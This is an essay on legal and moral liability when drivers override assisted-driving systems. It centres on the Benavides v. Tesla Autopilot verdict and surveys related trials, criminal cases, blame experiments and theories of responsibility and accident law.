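In Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in Miami found in August 2025 that a Tesla driver was 67% at fault for a fatal crash and Tesla was 33% at fault. The driver had overridden the car's speed control. The case is the fullest test so far of whether a driver's override frees the manufacturer from liability.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. He then pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the cruise control's speed limit, but the car kept steering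 itself.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 m), or 11 seconds at 62 mph. Hard braking (7 m/s²) would have stopped the car in 55 m, so an attentive driver could have waited nine seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

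The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and didn't brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert, but no cause was recorded. By then the car was about 46 m from the Tahoe, too close to stop.

### Who was driving once McGee pressed the pedal?

Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot, because McGee was speeding, looking for his phone and overriding the system, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was driving the car himself and that his recklessness was the only cause of the crash. It said that he was pressing the accelerator and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while he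 did so. It also said that the display had warned him that the cruise control wouldn't brake while he pressed the pedal, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, replied that Autopilot had still been on. McGee never pressed the pedal by more than 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles. They also blamed design choices Tesla made well before the override, which let McGee use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for and keep using it after he repeatedly stopped paying attention. They argued that if those choices foreseeably made him careless, his pressing the pedal didn't relieve Tesla of responsibility.

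Tesla gives too little weight to Autopilot's steering, because McGee might have looked up if he had needed to steer. The override doesn't explain the missed stop sign. Autopilot didn't stop for stop signs in 2019, so without the override the car would probably still have run through the junction at 45 mph, with a little over half the kinetic energy it actually had. It might have braked for the Tahoe, but the owner's manual warned drivers not to rely on it to brake for stationary vehicles.

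Tesla's argument about emergency braking was stronger. It said the 2019 system reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. The software that had detected the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and can't brake or steer. Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name any 2019 car that would have stopped, and according to its motion, they never tried to do so.

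The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, couldn't say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. The driver's override might have been why the emergency braking didn't work, but pressing the accelerator less than a fifth of the way down is poor evidence that a driver has seen the danger.

The two sides disagreed about what the override had disabled, so Judge Beth Bloom let Tesla show the jury crash tests of cars with driver assistance switched off. She left the jury to decide to what extent Autopilot had been engaged.

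### McGee's warnings and Tesla's advertising

The plaintiffs' strongest evidence came from the car's logs. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks the driver out for the rest of the trip after repeated warnings. He had learned to get around the lockouts by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On average, he had Autopilot running again within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

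Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because either Autopilot would have been unavailable that night or the threat of losing it would have made McGee pay attention. Tesla objected that a different penalty would have changed when the strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been suspended that night. It also pointed out that Moore's "empirical study" of suspensions consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners.

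Judge Bloom found the point about timing persuasive but left the jury to weigh it, and noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension. Moore's conclusion seems likely to be right even if his study was weak. McGee averaged nearly two strikeouts a week, so a one-week suspension policy would have either greatly reduced his use of Autopilot or led him to form much better habits.

Tesla's evidence about the last 20 seconds supports both sides. It shows that McGee was holding the wheel, which helps the argument that he was in control. It also shows that the monitoring system classified him as engaged while he was reaching for the floor, because it measured his hands and not his eyes.

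Tesla could reasonably answer that only four cars on sale in 2019 watched the driver with a camera, and that only the Cadillac CT6, whose system was hands-free, used maps to restrict where it worked. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the car was made, which protects manufacturers from hindsight. However, Cadillac had shown that restricting a system to suitable roads was feasible, and Tesla needed no new technology to make a lockout last longer than a roadside stop.

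The evidence on marketing was more mixed. McGee said that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did not affect his decision to buy the car. He knew that the car wouldn't stop at signs and that he was responsible for driving it. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, since a driver can accept responsibility for a car and still rely on its software.

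Judge Bloom admitted some of Musk's statements as evidence of what an ordinary buyer would expect, whether or not McGee had heard them. She also called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. In a fleet of a million cars, that share would be about 70,000 drivers.

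### The damages and the appeal

The judge had dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, so the jury considered defective design and failure to warn. It valued the losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla didn't have to cover his share. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

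Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Its share of the compensation was less than that, and only the punitive damages brought the total above the offer.

The punitive damages are also the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner, another case about a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. It reasoned that Tesla's technology met industry standards and that the company had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases is materially identical. Before the trial, however, Judge Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find Tesla recklessly disregarded human life for profit.

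The size of the award is also in dispute. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. An award of $200 million is well within three times $129 million, but it is 4.7 times the $42.6 million that Tesla itself owes. Tesla argues that the smaller figure is the right base, and that the US Constitution requires an even lower limit. These are the main possible results, leaving aside a new trial or a cut in the compensation itself:

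| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
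| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). In a motion two months earlier, Tesla had said that the court had already rejected the accusation that the company withheld evidence in bad faith. Tesla had also asked for a new trial in that motion, arguing that the plaintiffs' talk of a cover-up had inflamed the jury.

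In February 2026 the judge upheld the whole verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size probably depends on whether a company can predict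 what a jury will punish.

In September the plaintiffs told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to McGee. In November Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal appears to be undecided.

### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla had won both of its earlier jury trials over Autopilot crashes, in California state courts in 2023.

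Justine Hsu was driving her Tesla Model S on a Los Angeles city street in 2019 with Autopilot on when the car swerved into a kerb. The airbag fractured her jaw. She sued Tesla for more than $3 million over both Autopilot and the airbag. Tesla replied that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. The jury awarded her nothing in April 2023, and jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car didn't drive itself.

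Micah Lee's Tesla Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The crash killed Lee and seriously injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had turned the wheel sharply by mistake, and relied on an internal Tesla analysis of incorrect steering commands. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear whether Autopilot had been on. In October 2023 the jury found no manufacturing defect.

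The jury in Lee's case, the first fatal Autopilot trial, took four days to clear Tesla and split nine to three, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) says that it "had no trouble" doing so.

| | Hsu | Lee | Benavides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was hurt | Driver | Driver and two passengers | Two people outside the car |
| Was Autopilot on? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, with the speed control overridden |
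| Main complaint | Steering and airbag | A mistaken steering command | Driver monitoring, unsuitable roads, warnings |
| Jury's finding | Tesla not liable | Tesla not liable | Tesla 33% at fault |

The cases differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference changed the result. The injured people in Florida had never agreed to supervise the software, and a jury could compensate them without rewarding a careless driver. The plaintiffs also didn't need to prove that the software had steered wrongly. They could accept that McGee was badly at fault and still argue that Tesla should have expected drivers like him.

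Tesla's manual helped the company in one trial and hurt it in another. In Hsu's case, the instruction not to use Autopilot on city streets showed that she had misused the car. In the Florida case, a similar instruction helped show that Tesla knew where Autopilot was unsuitable but let drivers switch it on there.

The Florida plaintiffs could also use NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot's driver monitoring, which the agency published in April 2024, after both California trials. Tesla objected that the criticism came five years after McGee's crash and was unrelated to it.

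### Cases that never reached a jury

Most claims end before trial. Suits against Tesla over crashes are often dismissed or settled, as Fortune (2025) noted when the Florida trial began.

The family of the driver who died at Mountain View sued Tesla, and the company settled on confidential terms in April 2024, just as the trial was due to start. A jury would have had to decide how much blame belongs to a driver who knew about a fault and had overridden it twice before. In September 2025, a few weeks after the Florida verdict, Tesla settled a California suit over the death of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died after a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's pickup truck from behind.

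A settlement doesn't show whether the company feared losing or just wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. If Tesla settles the claims it expects to lose, juries will hear only the cases it thought it could win, and its trial record will look better than it would if every claim went to trial.

### Criminal charges after Tempe and Gardena

When cars have crashed under software control, prosecutors have charged the human drivers and not the companies. The best-known case followed the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running an automated driving system under development, and Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if needed.

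The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path correctly. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It had also programmed the software to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 35 cm in that time at 39 mph. Taking the wheel switched the system off, so a log that recorded only who had control at impact would have shown Vasquez in control.

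In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and gave almost no explanation. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. Her lawyers said she had been listening to a television show on one phone and checking work messages on another. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

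The case for blaming Vasquez is stronger than for most drivers because she was employed to watch the road. But Uber had designed her job and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB named Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers as a contributing cause of the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days, so no court examined the company's share of the responsibility.

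On 29 December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The case was believed to be the first felony prosecution in the United States over a death involving a partially automated driving system, according to TRT World (2022).

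A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. The data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash, and police put the car's speed at 74 mph. As in McGee's case, a hand on the wheel met the monitoring system's requirement but didn't mean the driver would stop. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

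Both defendants avoided prison. Neither went to trial, so no jury had to decide whether relying on the software made their inattention less blameworthy. A person is also much easier to prosecute than a company. A prosecutor can show that a driver failed to look at the road, whereas many people usually contribute to the decisions behind a design, and it may be that none of them was criminally negligent individually.

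### Judgments in Europe

Few well-known European judgments deal with injuries caused by assisted driving. This may be partly because victims have less reason to sue a carmaker in countries like Germany, where a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable. Two judgments about other matters are relevant to overrides.

In 2017, Bhavesh Patel switched on Autopilot on Britain's M1 motorway and moved to the passenger seat, where he couldn't reach the pedals. Nobody was hurt. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving in 2018, and the court banned him from driving for 18 months and ordered 100 hours of unpaid work. The court punished him for giving up the ability to override the software, even though the software had made no mistake.

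In 2022 a Munich court ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 a customer had paid for a Model X. An expert had found that Autopilot didn't reliably recognise obstacles, such as a narrowing lane at roadworks, and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla argued that Autopilot wasn't designed for city traffic. The court answered that drivers couldn't be expected to keep switching it on and off, because that would distract them.

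Tesla had successfully used much the same argument against Hsu. The Munich case was about whether a buyer had received what she paid for, so it doesn't establish who would be liable for a crash. But the court treated the effort of constantly correcting a system as a fault in the product, and that reasoning would also apply to a crash.

### How far the Florida verdict reaches

The jury may have found Autopilot defective because it let drivers stop paying attention, as the verdict is often described, but Tesla argues in its motion that there is no way to tell which of the plaintiffs' theories the jurors accepted. They may have blamed the monitoring, the lack of restrictions on where Autopilot worked, the emergency braking or the warnings. They also did not explain how they arrived at 33%.

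Other juries don't have to follow the verdict. A ruling by the Eleventh Circuit would bind federal trial courts in three states, but only on how to interpret Florida law, and Florida's own courts could later reject that interpretation.

Nearly all the civil cases also involve Teslas built before 2020. Tesla has sold far more cars with this kind of system than most of its competitors. A company whose car monitors the driver's eyes and locks out repeat offenders could better answer the evidence about strikeouts, but it could not argue that such monitoring was rare.

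The verdict does show that an override needn't be a complete defence. The jurors knew that McGee had pressed the accelerator, ignored warnings and blamed himself, but they still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. Legislators could prevent similar verdicts. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can refile it in the next session.

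## Studies and theories of blame

The jury in Benavides v. Tesla assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver without explaining why. Researchers can get closer to people's reasons for assigning blame by giving many participants nearly identical crash stories, changing one fact at a time and comparing the answers. These studies can show whom people blame, but they can't establish whether that blame is justified.

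### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

In Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and the combination of a machine as main driver and a human as second driver resembled an assisted driving system. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100.

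In some stories the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever had made the mistake more, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second, and whether that was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. If a car that can suppress a driver's input under UN Regulation 157 blocked a swerve that would have saved someone, people would therefore probably blame the car heavily.

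In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to override. Both had made a mistake, and participants rated the human as more to blame in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Human's rating minus machine's |
|---|---|---|
| 1: short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: a choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
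| 4: realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: same as Study 4, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The best sample showed the smallest gap, 2.6 points out of 100, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.3. A gap that small is hardly a strong prejudice against drivers, though its direction seems reliable, since 82% of the demographic groups in that sample blamed the human more.

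Participants didn't consistently put more blame on the driver who had the last chance to prevent the crash. Once the researchers had accounted for whether each driver was human, being the second driver changed the rating by between −6.8 and +1.7 points. Participants blamed humans more in either role, so the power to override doesn't seem to explain the difference.

In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame, but only 59.5 if a human supervisor had also failed to act, even though the software made the same mistake in both cases. Awad and colleagues don't know why. They point to earlier research in which people found a voluntary act a better explanation than a physical cause, and people may see software as something between the two.

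These experiments didn't vary how many seconds the human had, whether the car asked for help or what the manufacturer called the system. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people stories in which a partially automated car crashed after requiring the driver to take over at once. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash. David Abbink, one of the researchers, calls this mismatch a "culpability gap" in TU Delft's summary of the study. Participants might have blamed a driver with full control even more, so the mismatch doesn't prove that they ignored the driver's difficulty.

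The 2026 survey *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances in which nobody on board had to touch the controls, so it can't show how an available override changes blame.

### From survey answers to jury verdicts

Awad and colleagues expect juries to let manufacturers off too lightly when both the driver and the car make mistakes, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when people blamed drivers for crashes, and manufacturers had little reason to make cars that protected their occupants. But courts also helped change that, as the Larsen decision of 1968 shows.

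*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) draws on earlier lawsuits over vehicle defects and concludes that manufacturers are right to worry about juries. That could be true even when juries mostly blame the driver. A Florida jury blamed the driver twice as much as Tesla and still awarded $242.6 million against the company.

The ratings also don't divide fault between the human and the machine. In the national sample, they averaged about 69 points for the human and about 67 for the machine. A jury that turned those ratings into percentages would put 51% of the fault on the human and 49% on the manufacturer. Under pure comparative fault, as in California, such a small bias would hardly change the damages. But in most states, including Texas, a driver who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing.

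Short stories also leave out much of what happens at a trial. The reader is told that both drivers made a mistake, whereas jurors hear experts disagree about it and have to decide for themselves. Participants in the first two studies answered alone, for 30 to 50 cents. Jurors argue with each other, receive instructions on the law and know that their answer will cost someone money. They also hear about the company's past conduct, such as how easily the Florida driver got around his 23 lockouts.

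Awad and colleagues reply that hypothetical stories are less misleading about how people judge others than about what people would do themselves. That is reasonable, but it supports using the stories to predict first reactions, not verdicts. Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Plenty of blame to go around*, based their story on a real fatal crash for two studies of 310 and 260 people. This makes the story more realistic, but a mock jury that heard evidence and deliberated would be a better test. The first two studies by Awad and colleagues also date from 2017, before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and public opinion may have changed since.

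### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can hold the nearest operator responsible for an automated system's failure, though the operator had little power to control it. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators overrode an automatic safety system. A valve jammed open, cooling water drained away and backup pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the reactor core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

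Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. But the designers had given them poor information, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators could override the pumps, but they couldn't use that power well without knowing the water level.

She finds a similar problem in aviation. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover fails, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's. UN Regulation 157 could encourage the same reasoning about cars. A car that waits ten seconds after a transition demand has met that rule even if the driver has not understood the situation.

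Operators aren't always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technician could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had already identified the manufacturer's fault by the time the story became public. An operator therefore seems most likely to be blamed for a machine's failure if they appear to have been able to prevent the accident, as a driver with a steering wheel and a brake pedal nearly always does.

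Elish chose a few famous accidents, so she can't show how common the pattern is, and she writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. The experiments by Awad and colleagues partly support her, since the machine received 16 fewer points of blame when a human supervised it. But it still received 59.5 points, so the human's presence reduced its blame only in part.

The idea is an incomplete guide to who deserves blame because it doesn't specify how little control is too little to justify blame. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with bad information. A driver watching a video isn't in the same position, even if the car's design made watching one tempting.

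### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have tried to define how much control is enough. They developed their theory of meaningful human control for the debate about autonomous weapons and then extended it to cars. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The system can include the driver as well as the software. A cyclist in the lane is a reason to slow down, and a car that slows for cyclists in sunshine but not in rain doesn't track that reason well enough to drive in the rain.

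The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. That person's decision may come well before the crash. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of impact but is still responsible for having chosen to drink.

A working override doesn't guarantee that anyone both knows the software's limits and accepts responsibility for supervising it. Suppose the engineers know that the software often misses stationary vehicles but think that supervision is the driver's job. The driver accepts that job but thinks the software will brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and they describe a similar one between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

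The theory is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Tesla's speed offset responded to a driver's wish to exceed the speed limit, but not to legislators' reasons for setting it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, have worked on turning the tracking condition into design requirements for cars with systems like Autopilot. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that designers cannot use the theory until an ambiguity in it is resolved. Without agreement on whose reasons count, a manufacturer could probably claim that almost any system tracks someone's reasons.

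Control is also difficult to measure. In the Delft overtaking experiment, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) found that drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the software steered against each other. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reanalysed interviews with Tesla drivers. Both studies concern drivers' experience of control, which can differ from how much control they have.

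### Making someone pay to prevent crashes

Economists usually judge a liability rule by how well it reduces the combined cost of crashes and crash prevention. On this view, the law should generally put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do so.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the usual rules give too little incentive when two fully automated cars collide. Suppose each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. If each must compensate the other, the payments cancel out, and each owner still bears only $25,000. Shavell would make each pay the damages to the state instead:

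| Rule | Pays in damages | Receives | Own loss | Total cost to each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each compensates the other | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each pays the state | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Under this rule, each owner faces the full cost of the crash, which gives them the right incentive to buy a safer car and avoid journeys that aren't worth the risk. The state could instead charge manufacturers, who would pass the cost on through a fee per mile. Injured people would rely on their own insurance. The two owners would have a joint incentive of $50,000 to hide the crash, but Shavell expects automated cars to record it electronically.

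Abraham and Rabin (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose that manufacturers pay for nearly all injuries arising from the operation of Level 4 and 5 vehicles, whether or not there was a defect. As in workers' compensation, a manufacturer-financed fund would cover all medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages and up to $1 million for a death. In return, victims would mostly lose the right to sue. The scheme would start once Level 4 and 5 vehicles made up a quarter of registered vehicles.

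Shavell objects that strict manufacturer liability of this kind gives no better incentives than no liability. Without liability, owners would bear their own losses and so would demand safe cars anyway. This assumes that buyers can judge how safe a car is. Abraham and Rabin doubt that the market works so well, because buyers would have to compare insurance quotes for each model, and manufacturers would have to work out which sales they had lost as a result. They are probably right, since even NHTSA's public data can't be used to calculate crash rates by brand.

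Shavell's objection also applies mainly to crashes between cars. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers almost all the harm, so the payments don't cancel out. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well in such cases if careless victims receive less compensation.

Neither proposal focuses on supervised driving. Shavell thinks payment to the state could work for human drivers too, but warns that they might hide crashes. Abraham and Rabin exclude even Level 3, because working out whether the software or a negligent takeover caused a crash would be "a game not worth the candle". Ordinary negligence and product liability law would therefore still apply to the cars in which overrides matter most.

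### Three seconds to override

Suppose an assisted driving system is steering a car at 80 km/h. The car rounds a bend, and a pedestrian standing in the lane comes into view three seconds, or 67 m, ahead. The software doesn't detect her. The driver has been reading a message for two seconds and looks up one second before impact, too late to do much. Hard braking (7 m/s²) would stop the car in 35 m, so a driver watching the road would have had about 1.4 seconds to start braking. The driver had accepted a notice to stay attentive, and the car warns drivers only after they look away for five seconds.

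This driver is only partly a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense. Three seconds would probably have been enough for someone watching the road to react, and the driver chose to read the message. But the manufacturer built a system that depends on constant attention and then allowed five seconds of inattention, a decision that would be hidden if only the driver were blamed. Elish's idea is a good reason to look for that decision, but it doesn't explain how to divide the fault.

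The software failed to track the most important reason to brake, and so did the car and driver together. Tracing depends on what people knew. If the driver understood that the software could miss a pedestrian, responsibility traces to the decision to pick up the phone, much as a drunk driver's traces to the decision to drink. It may also trace to a manager who had data on how often drivers looked away and approved the five-second limit anyway. If the driver had good reason to trust the software and nobody at the company felt responsible for it, there is a responsibility gap. The victim still needs compensation, but the theory doesn't determine who should pay.

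On the economic view, the driver could have prevented the crash with almost no effort by leaving the phone alone. But liability only helps if it changes what people do, and Abraham and Rabin point out that a driver's insurer usually pays, so the main consequence for the driver is a higher premium later. Liability may change a manufacturer's behavior more. In an invented example, 100,000 of these cars have ten such crashes a year at $5 million each, and better monitoring costs $60 per car and prevents four of them. A manufacturer liable for these crashes would spend $6 million to save $20 million a year. Making the manufacturer pay could therefore save lives even when the driver could have prevented the crash more easily.

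### The case for holding the driver responsible

There is a good case for holding this driver responsible. The driver chose to switch the system on and benefited from it. The manufacturer had warned that the system needed supervision, and putting down a phone takes no special training. If the law excused such drivers, more of them might read messages.

A driver's choice to use the system matters more to the driver's own claim for damages than to an injured pedestrian's, because the pedestrian never agreed to rely on anyone's supervision. The value of a warning depends on what drivers must do to follow it. They can easily obey an instruction not to use a phone, but staying ready for hours in case the system makes a rare mistake is much harder.

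The worry about carelessness is also reasonable. Awad and colleagues suggest that people might even learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. Few drivers would risk their lives for that, but some would probably look away more often if they expected no consequences. The law can discourage this without making the driver pay all the compensation. Fines, lost licences and lockouts affect the driver directly, whereas insurance covers most damages. The manufacturer could therefore compensate the pedestrian while the state punishes the driver for using the phone.

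That arrangement would be unfair to a driver who was watching the road and thought the car would brake, like those who crashed in Volvo's experiments. Punishing such drivers would probably prevent few crashes, because they are already watching the road.
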